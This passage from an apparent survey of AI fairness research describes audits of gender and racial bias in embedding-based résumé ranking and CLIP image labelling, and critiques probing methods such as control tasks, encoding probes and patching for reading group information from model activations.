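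The correlation may also be weak because the models differ too little in bias. Suppose that, across a set of models, bias in the embeddings contributes a standard deviation of 4 points to the output gap, and unrelated influences contribute 3. The total standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. In a more uniform set, where bias in the embeddings varies only a quarter as much, its contribution falls to 1 point and the correlation to 1/√(1² + 3²) = 0.32, even though a given amount of bias has the same effect in both sets. Katô and Miyao raise this objection to the comparison of 19 ready-made models, none of which had been debiased. In the surname study, the decisions barely varied, so there was almost nothing for the associations to predict.

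Another possibility is that the output depends on the vectors but not on their cosines. In the experiments on static embeddings, a new classifier was trained on each altered embedding, and it could learn larger weights to compensate for a smaller component along the gender direction. The intrinsic score would then change while the output stayed the same, even though the classifier still relied on gender. These results therefore don't apply to systems that rank by cosine.

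Finally, there may be no causal link, either because the later parts of the system don't use the association or because the fine-tuning data outweighs it. A weak correlation alone doesn't prove that the link is absent. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that manipulating gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of language model, changed bias in a downstream task. Such an effect could exist in every model and still be hard to see when comparing models that also differ in size, training data and architecture.

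## Audits of systems that decide by embedding similarity

Geometry affects output most directly in systems that rank items by cosine similarity. Many search engines and résumé-matching tools work this way, and image models such as CLIP label pictures the same way. When such a tool matches résumés to a job advert, any change in the angle between a résumé's embedding and the advert's changes the résumé's score. Researchers usually audit these systems by changing one detail of an item, such as a name, and comparing its new score or rank with the old one.

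### When a shift of 0.01 changes a shortlist

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and a recruiter sees only the ten applications with the highest cosine similarity. With the name Jack at the top, one application scores 0.694 and ranks tenth. The next three score 0.689, 0.686 and 0.681. With the name Emma, the same application scores 0.684, so it falls to twelfth and misses the shortlist.

The same loss of 0.01 would not change the rank of an application in third place with a score of 0.731 if the fourth scored 0.715. In the middle of the ranking, where scores are close together, it might move an application from 40th place to 46th, but the recruiter wouldn't have seen it in either place.

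For a whole group, the effect depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose 500 men and 500 equally qualified women apply, the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.04, and every woman's score is reduced by 0.01. The top 100 then contains about 61 men and 39 women, so the women's selection rate is 64% of the men's. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign of discrimination. If the standard deviation were 0.10, the same reduction would give about 54 men and 46 women, a ratio of 84%. A stricter cut-off makes the imbalance worse. With a standard deviation of 0.04 and only ten places, the ratio falls to about 50%.

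A similarity shift of 0.01 can be large for real embedding models. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that résumés from the advertised occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than résumés from other occupations.

### Résumé retrieval in 2024

Wilson and Caliskan tested three of the best open embedding models for retrieval at the time, all derived from the language model Mistral 7B. The 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions came from public collections and covered nine occupations. They gave each résumé first names typical of Black men, Black women, White men or White women, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. They then selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity to each job description and used a chi-square test to check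 whether one group was selected significantly more often than another. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison involved 27 tests.

| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White names, Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Men's names, women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men, White women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| White women, Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
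| Black women, Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White men, Black men | 100% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of tests, not selection rates. A test counts as favouring White names whenever the difference is significant, however small, so the 85.1% doesn't mean White applicants filled 85.1% of the places. The results for gender are hard to reconcile. Men's names did better overall, but among White names and among Black names, women's names came out ahead in more tests than men's. Each comparison used its own pool and cut-off, which may explain part of the conflict.

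The result for race depended on the choice of names. In the main analysis, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large web corpus as the Black names, roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about as common as the Black names, the pattern reversed, with 51.9% of tests favouring Black names and 22.2% favouring White ones. Frequency therefore seems to matter, but this change also replaced nearly all the White names, and the new ones, such as Ethel, Wilbert and Timmy, may suggest a different age or class.

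Résumé length also affected the results. When the researchers kept only the name and job title, the share of tests favouring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%, and the share favouring women's names from 11.1% to 33.3%. A name makes up more of a short text and would be expected to have a larger effect, but that alone doesn't explain why the gains went to groups that had been favoured less often when the résumés were longer.

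### Ranking two versions of the same profile

A more direct design ranks two versions of one profile against the same competitors. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, used it to test 11 embedding models on synthetic freelancer profiles in five languages. A language model rewrote 669 profiles in the opposite gender, changing pronouns, grammatical endings and job titles but leaving skills and experience alone. A version's rank for a project is 1 plus the number of other profiles with a higher score. To measure the effect on a shortlist of ten, the researchers computed

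overlap = cases with both versions in the top 10 / cases with at least one version in the top 10,

where a case is one profile ranked for one project.

In English and Dutch, the overlap was 1.00 for every model, and ranks changed by less than half a place on average. The changes were much larger in French, Spanish and German. With the base version of E5, a widely used family of embedding models, switching the gender of a French profile moved it by an average of 525 places among about 4,000 profiles. The overlap was 0.20, so in four out of five cases only one version reached the top ten. The masculine version nearly always ranked higher. With Arctic Embed v2, the most accurate model at matching profiles to project descriptions, French profiles moved by an average of 114 places and the overlap was 0.74, but neither gender had a consistent advantage.

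The English results show why an audit should measure the size of an effect as well as its direction. With E5-base, almost every change in rank favoured the masculine version, but the average change was 0.41 places and the top ten stayed the same. This is compatible with Wilson and Caliskan's results, because the English versions differed only in a few pronouns, not in names. Jouanneau and colleagues computed 95% intervals by resampling the projects, so the intervals don't cover uncertainty about which profiles they rewrote.

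Rankings can change noticeably even when scores change little on average. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (August 2026) tested a matching pipeline on 100 synthetic candidates for each of five jobs. The baseline version of each candidate was a young man with a French name who lived nearby. They compared it with nine versions that differed in some combination of gender, origin, age, distance, languages and disability.

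The average score rose slightly for all nine versions, by between 0.0013 and 0.0074. Only the largest increase, for older women with a disability and a French name, was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.003). Yet candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places, depending on the version. The two results differ partly because individual rises and falls cancel out in the average score, while the rank measure ignores direction. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates entered or left the top ten. Since the top ten held only a tenth of the candidates, and each departure made room for one arrival, 8% to 16% of those on the shortlist lost their places.

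It is unclear how much of this movement the demographic details caused. A language model first turns each résumé into a structured summary, and its summaries may vary even when those details make no difference. The audit had no control in which a résumé was reworded but the person's identity stayed the same. Yashwant and colleagues also ranked each version only against candidates with the same combination of traits. If every candidate with a disability scored 0.01 lower, their ranks within that group would stay the same, although they would fall behind in a mixed pool. Such a penalty could be seen only in the scores, which showed none. All the results come from a single run, and the researchers say the trials should be repeated before anyone relies on the findings.

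### Scrubbed biographies and fine-tuned models

An employer might try to prevent gender bias by deleting names and pronouns from applicants' biographies. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested this with 24,000 synthetic applicants and nine embedding models, from GloVe to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They trained a small network to predict each applicant's gender from the biography's embedding and some facts about qualifications. The network was correct for 96.9% to 99.5% of applicants with the original biographies and for 74.5% to 80.2% after names and pronouns were deleted, compared with about 50% for guessing.

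Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then trained a second network to score applicants, using past scores that had been deliberately biased towards men. This network learns its own weights, so its rankings reflect the biased scores as well as the embeddings. The top 100 contained about 19 to 25 women when the network used the original biographies, depending on the embedding model. When it used the scrubbed biographies, the less common gender filled about 40 to 48 places.

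More accurate gender predictions by the first network did not reliably mean a more uneven ranking. After scrubbing, the predictions were most accurate with text-embedding-3-large, yet its ranking was one of the most even, with a split of about 46 to 54. Predictions were less accurate with the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but its ranking had a split of 40 to 60. One possible reason is that the network using text-embedding-3-large reproduced the biased scores less accurately, which would tend to make its ranking fairer. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys give no confidence intervals, and some of the differences between models are tiny. For example, a gap of two percentage points in the share of the best-qualified men who reached the top 100 is a single applicant.

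Developers can also change the geometry when they fine-tune an embedding model for job matching. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared two fine-tuning methods using 99,000 online biographies from 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav computed the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies and treated a lower value as a sign of more bias. The original model, E5-base, averaged 0.776. Training it to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant lowered this by 0.012, which was not significant (95% interval from a fall of 0.028 to a rise of 0.002, p = 0.218). Knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, lowered it by 0.177 (95% interval 0.167 to 0.187).

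The second fall is statistically clear, but it may have little to do with gender. If distillation pushes all biographies further apart, the cosine between a man's biography and a woman's falls along with the cosine between two men's. The result was indeed unstable, and sometimes reversed, when Yadav first subtracted the average vector from every embedding or removed the strongest directions. Comparing these cosines with those between biographies of the same gender would help separate the two explanations. A second test gives some support to the gender explanation. In it, the distilled model placed sentences closer to stereotypical completions about professions than to anti-stereotypical ones. The difference was small (0.013, p = 0.0004) but remained significant after correction for the 24 comparisons in that test. The study did not measure rankings.

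Yadav also found a serious mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, which had treated every pairing of a man's biography with a woman's as a separate observation, up to 290 million pairs for one profession. Each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so the test greatly overstated the evidence and gave a p-value of almost 0 for a difference of 0.0046. The corrected test uses one score per profession, which leaves 28 data points. Wilson and Caliskan's chi-square tests may have a similar problem, because the study reused the same few dozen names with every résumé.

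### Labelling images

Training a CLIP model on captioned pictures places each picture's embedding close to its caption's. In zero-shot labelling, the system labels a new picture without further training by embedding a list of possible captions and choosing the one whose embedding has the highest cosine with the picture's. Suppose a photograph of a woman in a white coat has a cosine of 0.262 with "a photo of a doctor" and 0.258 with "a photo of a nurse". A rise of 0.01 in the second cosine would change the label, though it would not if the first cosine were 0.290.

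In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests, including versions of the image association test, on 131 CLIP models. The tests measured how close the embeddings of flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and social groups are to those of pleasant and unpleasant words or images.

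The training dataset was the best predictor of the effect sizes. Compared with models trained on CC12M, a dataset that replaces people's names with the word "person", effect sizes were 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION and 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN, whose creators used a neural network to select good image–caption pairs. The number of parameters, the type of architecture and the size of the dataset had no significant effect. The regression pooled all the tests, including those on flowers and weapons, so a larger effect size doesn't necessarily mean a stronger bias about people.

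Ghate and colleagues also correlated the effect sizes with the models' performance on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. The aggregate correlation was 0.56 for flowers and insects and 0.78 for instruments and weapons. For race, the correlation was significant only when the test used images alone (0.35). For gender, it was −0.51 in one setting and −0.27 in another. A positive effect size on the gender test meant that women were closer to pleasant things than men were, so the negative correlations mean that pleasant things tended to be relatively closer to men in the better-performing models.

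Performance on these tasks, which include recognising everyday objects and detecting eye disease in scans, doesn't measure biased treatment, because the overall score doesn't compare how a model labels pictures of different groups. A model that has learned more from its data will probably label pictures better and also place flowers nearer to pleasant words, an association that harms nobody. To test whether intrinsic bias predicts biased treatment, researchers could correlate it with, for instance, how much more often each model labels women doctors as nurses than men doctors. Even then the correlation might be weak, because a model's labels depend on the absolute size of the differences between cosines, which the effect size ignores.

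### What moved the vector?

Changing a name in a text can change the gender, race, age and class it suggests, as well as its length and frequency, all at once. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) replaced the names of people and countries in short film and book summaries with random ones, then compared the versions using 14 embedding models. The average cosine similarity between versions of the same summary was between 0.68 and 0.89. Similarity also fell when all the new names came from the same country, so changing names moves the vectors even when the new names don't signal a different nationality.

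An embedding can move a long way without changing a ranking, because only the part of the movement along the job advert's embedding affects the score. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.74 are 0.72 apart, so the score could change by anything from 0 to 0.72, depending on the direction of the movement.

A change in score after a name swap is not enough to show that a model reacted to race or gender. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, studied ColBERTv2, a search model that keeps a separate vector for each token. For every token in the query, the model finds the highest cosine with any token in the document, then adds up these values. With queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?", swapping one name for another changed a profile's score by an average of 11.4%. Substituting an invented string changed it by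 13.7%, and changing a number changed it by 1.5%. The estimates are rough because the study used only five pairs of substitutions of each kind.

Kong also tried to predict each name's effect on the part of the score that comes from words such as "who" and "is". The race and gender associated with the name explained 11% of the variation in this effect among names left out of the fitting, short letter sequences explained 13%, and the two together explained 19%. Spelling and social associations overlap, so these figures can't establish which one the model responds to.

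Using many names for each group helps because the quirks of individual names tend to average out, but differences between whole groups, such as name frequency, remain. The French profiles have the same problem even without names. A feminine job title such as "développeuse" is rarer than "développeur" and may be a worse match for the title in the project description. Either could lower a woman's rank even if the model had no unfavourable associations with women. The applicant is ranked lower whatever the cause, but a developer would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

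### The rest of the hiring process

An audit of the ranking alone can't show who gets the job. In Wilson and Caliskan's simulation, the ranking selects candidates for a hiring professional to assess. In other systems, a language model summarises each résumé or scores applicants directly. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tests the summarising step with 320 first names from eight groups, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) studies direct scoring.

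Later stages can increase or reduce an imbalance. In the example with 1,000 applicants, women reached the shortlist at 64% of the men's rate. If interviewers then choose women from the shortlist at 80% of the men's rate, the overall ratio falls to 51%. If they choose both at the same rate, it stays at 64%. It could also rise if careful interviewers notice that the women who made the shortlist despite losing 0.01 had to be slightly better matched to the job than the men at the cut-off, though interviewers still can't choose the women whom the ranking left out.

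## Probing studies: what can be read from the representations

Researchers usually study what a model has encoded about an applicant by training a probe to predict a property from the model's vectors. Swapping a name in the application shows only whether the system's output changes. A probe may succeed by using information that never affects the output, or by learning the task itself from its training examples. It can also fail when the model encodes the property clearly, if too few of the test texts mention it.

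### Training and scoring a probe

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, tested whether Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, encodes nationality when it writes academic prose. They had it write 270 introductions to research articles, using 45 prompts with six personas each, three British and three Chinese. For each text, they averaged the activations at a given layer over all the generated tokens to get one vector h of 2,560 numbers. A linear probe then estimated the probability that the persona was British as

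p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the British texts and low for the Chinese ones. The weights define a direction, and the prediction depends only on how far h extends along it.

With 2,560 weights and 216 training texts, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on other texts is informative. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the texts and tests on the rest, accuracy peaked at 96.8% at layer 18. The probe for that layer correctly classified all 54 texts that the researchers had set aside. A classifier given the words of the texts instead of the activations got 46% of them right.

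Jackson and colleagues found no significant difference between the British and Chinese texts in hedging, use of the passive or sentence structure. Nationality was therefore hard to detect in the writing, although a probe could easily decode it from the activations. The prompt specified the persona's nationality, and attention can copy this information to every later position, so the probe may have recovered a word from the prompt rather than a British or Chinese way of writing.

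### When the probe does the learning

A probe that predicts each word's part of speech from its activation can score well even if the activations encode only the word's identity and nothing about grammar. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from its activation could memorise that "nurse" is a noun and "the" is an article.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Nurse", for instance, might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined

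selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early contextual model, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have come close to that accuracy by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags only to 97.2%.

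Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from words being easier to identify there.

For a probe that predicts gender from job applications, a comparable control would assign each first name to group A or group B at random. If a probe trained on these groups could predict them for new applications with the same names, the gender probe's accuracy might also come from memorised names. Testing the gender probe on names absent from its training data would rule this out.

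A control task is useful only if a probe can do well on it by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task simply as one that gives the inputs random labels. Jackson and colleagues did this by shuffling the nationality labels among their texts. Accuracy fell to 49.9%, and they reported a selectivity of 0.469. But when every text has its own random label, memorising one text doesn't help a probe label another. Any probe would score about 50%, however much it could memorise, so this selectivity is just the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus chance.

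*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control better matched to the shortcut available to its probes. The probes predict whether patching with a given activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, so position still predicts the labels but nothing else about the activations does. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

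*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because it relies on a control task unlike real language, where a word such as "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points less than on the real one. This was the lowest selectivity of any probe in the comparison, but the method did best on another test in the same paper. One problem with selectivity is that memorising random tags is easier when the activations identify each word clearly, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers.

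*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. That method is the basis of the compression measure that Orgad and colleagues compared with output bias.

### Predicting the activations from the features

Probe accuracies for different properties can't be compared directly. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026) recovered the speaker's identity from the activations of wav2vec2, a speech model, with 94.5% accuracy, and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher accuracy for speaker identity doesn't mean that the speaker shapes the activations more than the speech sounds do.

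Their "encoding probe" works in the opposite direction and predicts the activations from a list of known features, such as the speaker, the sounds, the words and the grammar. The researchers then remove one set of features, fit the probe again and compute

contribution = unexplained variance without the feature set − unexplained variance with all features.

Suppose the known features of a set of job applications leave 40% of the variance in a model's activations unexplained. Leaving out the applicant's occupation raises this to 55%, and leaving out gender instead raises it to 41%, so occupation contributes 15 points and gender 1. An ordinary probe might still recover gender perfectly, because a small difference in activations between genders can be completely consistent across applications.

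In wav2vec2, sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did, although speaker identity was easier to decode. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to identify speakers. In the top layers of the fine-tuned model, a probe could still decode sounds better than chance, even though sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations.

The method also helps with the problem of memorised words. In BERT, removing grammatical features from the feature list left more of the variance in the activations unexplained, even when the list still contained a static embedding of each word. The activations therefore encode grammatical information beyond what those embeddings supply.

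A feature set can make a larger contribution without having a larger effect on the output. Shen and colleagues describe the method as observational, and warn that a feature set's contribution depends on how many numbers describe it and how detailed they are. Variance also depends on scale. In the invented example, suppose gender has its own axis, which accounts for 1% of the total variance. Stretching that axis tenfold multiplies its variance by 100 and raises gender's share of the total to about 50%. As with cosines, a linear read-out can compensate for the stretching, so the output need not change.

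### When a probe finds nothing

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that a probe may fail to detect gender even when the model encodes it, which could mislead an auditor. The paper evaluates probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random text from one group higher than a random text from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

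Their model assumes that a share α of the texts contain a marker such as "woman" or "Muslim". The activations of the marked texts form two bell-shaped clouds, one per group, with centres s standard deviations apart. The remaining texts are neutral, and their activations form a third cloud halfway between the two, whichever group they are labelled with. The highest AUC that any linear probe can reach is then

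AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The terms cover the cases where both texts in a comparison are marked, where only one is, and where neither is, so that the probe has to guess. If the clouds are far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1. With every text marked, the AUC is 1. With 30% marked, it is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755, although the model encodes the groups exactly as before. Nonlinear probes can't do better under these assumptions, because the neutral texts contain no information about the label.

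Hai and Li tested the formula on six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a marker, the probe's AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When 30% of 300 sentences had one, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, somewhat below the maximum, as expected for a probe trained on limited data. They then measured s on marked sentences and used the formula to predict the AUC for nine values of α. The typical error was 0.015, and the largest average error for any combination was 0.048. The fit is good partly because they assigned random labels to the neutral sentences, as the theory assumes.

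A perfect score also hides large differences between models. The separation s ranged from about 8 to 40, but any value above 4 gives an AUC of almost 1 when all the texts are marked.

A probe's ability to detect a signal also depends on the number of texts. If a probe finds no signal, its AUC on n texts varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), which is 0.033 for 300 texts. With 300 texts and well-separated clouds, a probe has an even chance of a significant result when 5% to 6% of the texts are marked. If only 2% are marked, even the best probe has an expected AUC of about 0.52, and a null result is almost no evidence about the model. To detect half the share of marked texts, a test needs about four times as many texts. Cross-validation adds noise, so Hai and Li raised their threshold for significance by 40%.

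Their theory also implies that if the activations lie on a sphere, there is a limit to what a linear probe can detect, because the straight-line distance between two groups can't exceed the sphere's diameter. Simulations confirmed this limit, but the curvature estimates for real models were too rough to test it on those models. According to the theory, a probe also does worse if the group direction overlaps with another concept that varies widely, such as occupation.

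In one experiment, they trained a gender probe only on explicitly gendered sentences, then applied it to 160 neutral sentences about 16 stereotypically male or female professions. It separated the two kinds of profession with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The direction that distinguishes men from women therefore seems to encode occupational stereotypes too. However, the sample is small. If each profession counts as one observation, the AUC of an uninformative probe would have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the lower results could be due to chance.

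A probe trained directly on the professions reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same 16 professions recur in several sentence frames and the probe may have memorised each profession's label. Training the probe on random labels, one per profession, would show how well it can memorise them.

### What the probe weights and what changes the output

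Even when a probe's direction affects the output, its weights can be a poor guide to which parts of the activation matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They prompted the model to answer incorrectly, and its output was "True" or "False".

They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of learned directions, or features. It has 16,384 features, of which only a few are active at a time. If feature i has direction d(i) and strength f(i), the probe's reading is approximately

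w · h ≈ Σ f(i) (w · d(i)).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w · d(i), which measures how closely each is aligned with the probe. They also ranked them by how much a tiny change in each feature's strength would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both lists, although chance alone would give less than one.

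They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest estimated effect on the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its reading more than the features on both lists did, but flipped only half as many answers. One reason is that alignment does not measure how strongly a feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 2 contributes nothing to the reading if it is never active, while one with an alignment of 0.5 and a strength of 10 contributes 5. The most successful set was chosen using both alignment and strength.

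Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so what the probe found was relevant, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. The result is a reason not to infer what a model uses from a probe's largest weights, but it comes from one main task, one layer and one model. In a run with 800 statements, removing the features on both lists caused 90 flips, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips don't mean that the model became more honest.

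Another problem is that probes with similar accuracy can have very different weights. Tiwari and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the probes trained with the strongest penalty and with no penalty shared only about 4 of their 30 most heavily weighted features.

### A map of survey answers inside Mistral-7B

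Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, for example by telling a model to answer as a Democrat aged 30 to 49. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked whether the geometry of a model's representations of such identities matches real differences in opinion, and whether it affects the model's answers. The study compared Mistral-7B, an open language model, with the American Trends Panel, a series of surveys by the Pew Research Center.

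The comparison covered 169 demographic groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu. For every pair of groups of the same type, Robbani computed the average Wasserstein distance between their answers to up to 300 questions. This distance measures what share of one group's answers would have to move along the response scale, and how far, to match the other group's. If 20% of the answers must move by one step, the distance is 0.2.

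The model received only a short description of each cell, such as a Democrat aged 30 to 49. Robbani took the activation at the last token and computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each pair of cells. This gave a matrix of distances for the model alongside the one for people. Correlating such matrices is called representational similarity analysis. It requires no trained probe, and it tests how the cells are arranged rather than whether each can be identified.

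Suppose the survey distances between three cells are 0.05 for A and B, 0.16 for B and C, and 0.20 for A and C. The model's corresponding distances are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.05. A and B are the closest pair in both, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed, so the rank correlation is 0.5. In the study, the smallest type had 18 cells, so it had 153 pairwise distances.

Robbani repeated the comparison at 1,089 places in the network. Of these, 1,024 were attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, which here output 128 numbers each. Picking the best of so many places inflates the correlation. When the cells were shuffled, the best head's correlation still exceeded 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type, in 5% of shuffles. The corrected figures below come from choosing a head on some prompts or cells and scoring it on others.

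| Type of cell | Corrected correlation with the survey | Effect of swapping the identity (% of error) | p-value for patching at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

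Groups defined by age and party, or by education and income, tend to lie close together in the model when they give similar answers. The correlation was weakest for race and religion, ranging from 0.16 to 0.45 at the best head depending on the wording of the prompt.

Similar labels often describe similar groups, so the wording of the labels could explain some of the match. Robbani therefore tested a single head that did well across all types, controlling for label similarity. The head's correlation remained significant for every type except race and religion (0.23, p = 0.056). Qwen3-8B-Base, from another model family, showed the same pattern.

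This geometry had little effect on the answers. On the study's original questions, replacing the whole identity in the prompt brought the prediction about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, which is under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. On another set of questions, used for the table, the average change was 3.2%, and for an instruction-tuned version of Mistral it was 3.9%.

These percentages understate how much the model's answers depend on identity, because they measure the change in its answers against its error rather than against the real difference between groups. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 points in the survey and by 1.7 points in the model's answers. The model reproduced about 15% of the real difference, which is still very little.

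To test whether the geometry has a causal effect, Robbani patched activations between groups, replacing the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer, at the token that specified the identity, with those from another group's prompt. If the model uses this information, its prediction should move towards the other group's real answers. The experiment used 12 pairs of groups for each type, with 20 questions per pair.

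Patching at layer 11, which was chosen in advance because of the earlier results, had an effect that survived correction for multiple tests for only one of the six types, race and ideology. This type had one of the weakest matches with the survey. The patch achieved 42% of the effect of swapping the whole identity in the prompt. Education and income had one of the best matches, and a full swap changed the answers more for this type than for any other, but patching had no significant effect at any layer. Across the six types, a better match with the survey was not associated with a larger effect from patching.

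Patching only the head that did well across all types never moved the answers significantly toward the other group's real answers. For race and religion, it moved them further away, and in all 12 pairs it did worse than patching a random head.

The null results are less certain than the positive one. With 12 pairs per type, the test could easily miss a small effect, and six types are too few to estimate how the match and the causal effect are related. Patching a single layer can also fail if other layers carry the same information. For age and party, also patching a second layer made little difference, but Robbani did not try this for education and income. The patching experiments cover only Mistral-7B, and the predictions come from the probabilities of answer letters, not from free text.

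The geometry also changes once the prompt contains a survey question. At the position where the model answers, the correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.10, while the one for race and religion rose from 0.33 to 0.49. A good match in a short description of a person may therefore not hold when the model answers. Robbani still found no relationship between these new correlations and the causal effect at layer 11.

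Finally, a linear probe trained on real survey answers used the same head's activations to predict each group's responses. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But when a group was left out of training, the probe's training data still included other groups' answers to the same questions, and simply averaging those answers worked better than any probe. For age and party, the average was 0.133 from the survey answers, compared with 0.211 for a probe and 0.300 for the model. The probes were also almost useless for ranking the groups on a given question, with correlations of at most 0.07. Their advantage over the model came from learning how people in general answer each question rather than how the groups differ.

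### What a probe can establish on its own

A successful probe shows that a classifier trained on labelled examples can recover a property from a particular layer, for a particular kind of input. If a probe can recover gender from the activations, a developer who trains a new classifier on them should guard against that classifier learning to use gender too. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the last layer on unbalanced data, most of the bias returned.

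Showing that information is absent would in principle be more decisive than showing that it is present, because later layers can't use what they don't receive. A failed linear probe doesn't show absence, even with plenty of labelled texts, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly or sit at another position in the text, from which attention can still retrieve it.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations, for example by erasing the direction the probe reads, and check whether the output changes.

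## Erasure experiments: removing a group direction and watching the output

If a model relies on an applicant's gender, removing gender from its activations should change its decisions. In an erasure experiment, researchers edit the vectors in this way and compare the outputs before and after. The simplest edit is the subtraction from the "nurse" example. For any vector x and a direction d of length 1, the formula is

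x′ = x − (x · d) d.

In an invented example, the gender direction is d = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation for Emma's application is x = (3.8, 3.4). Their dot product is 5, so erasing the gender direction subtracts 5d = (3, 4) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6). If the next step computes a score w · x, the erasure removes the gender part of that score, (x · d)(w · d).

### Debiased words that still cluster by gender

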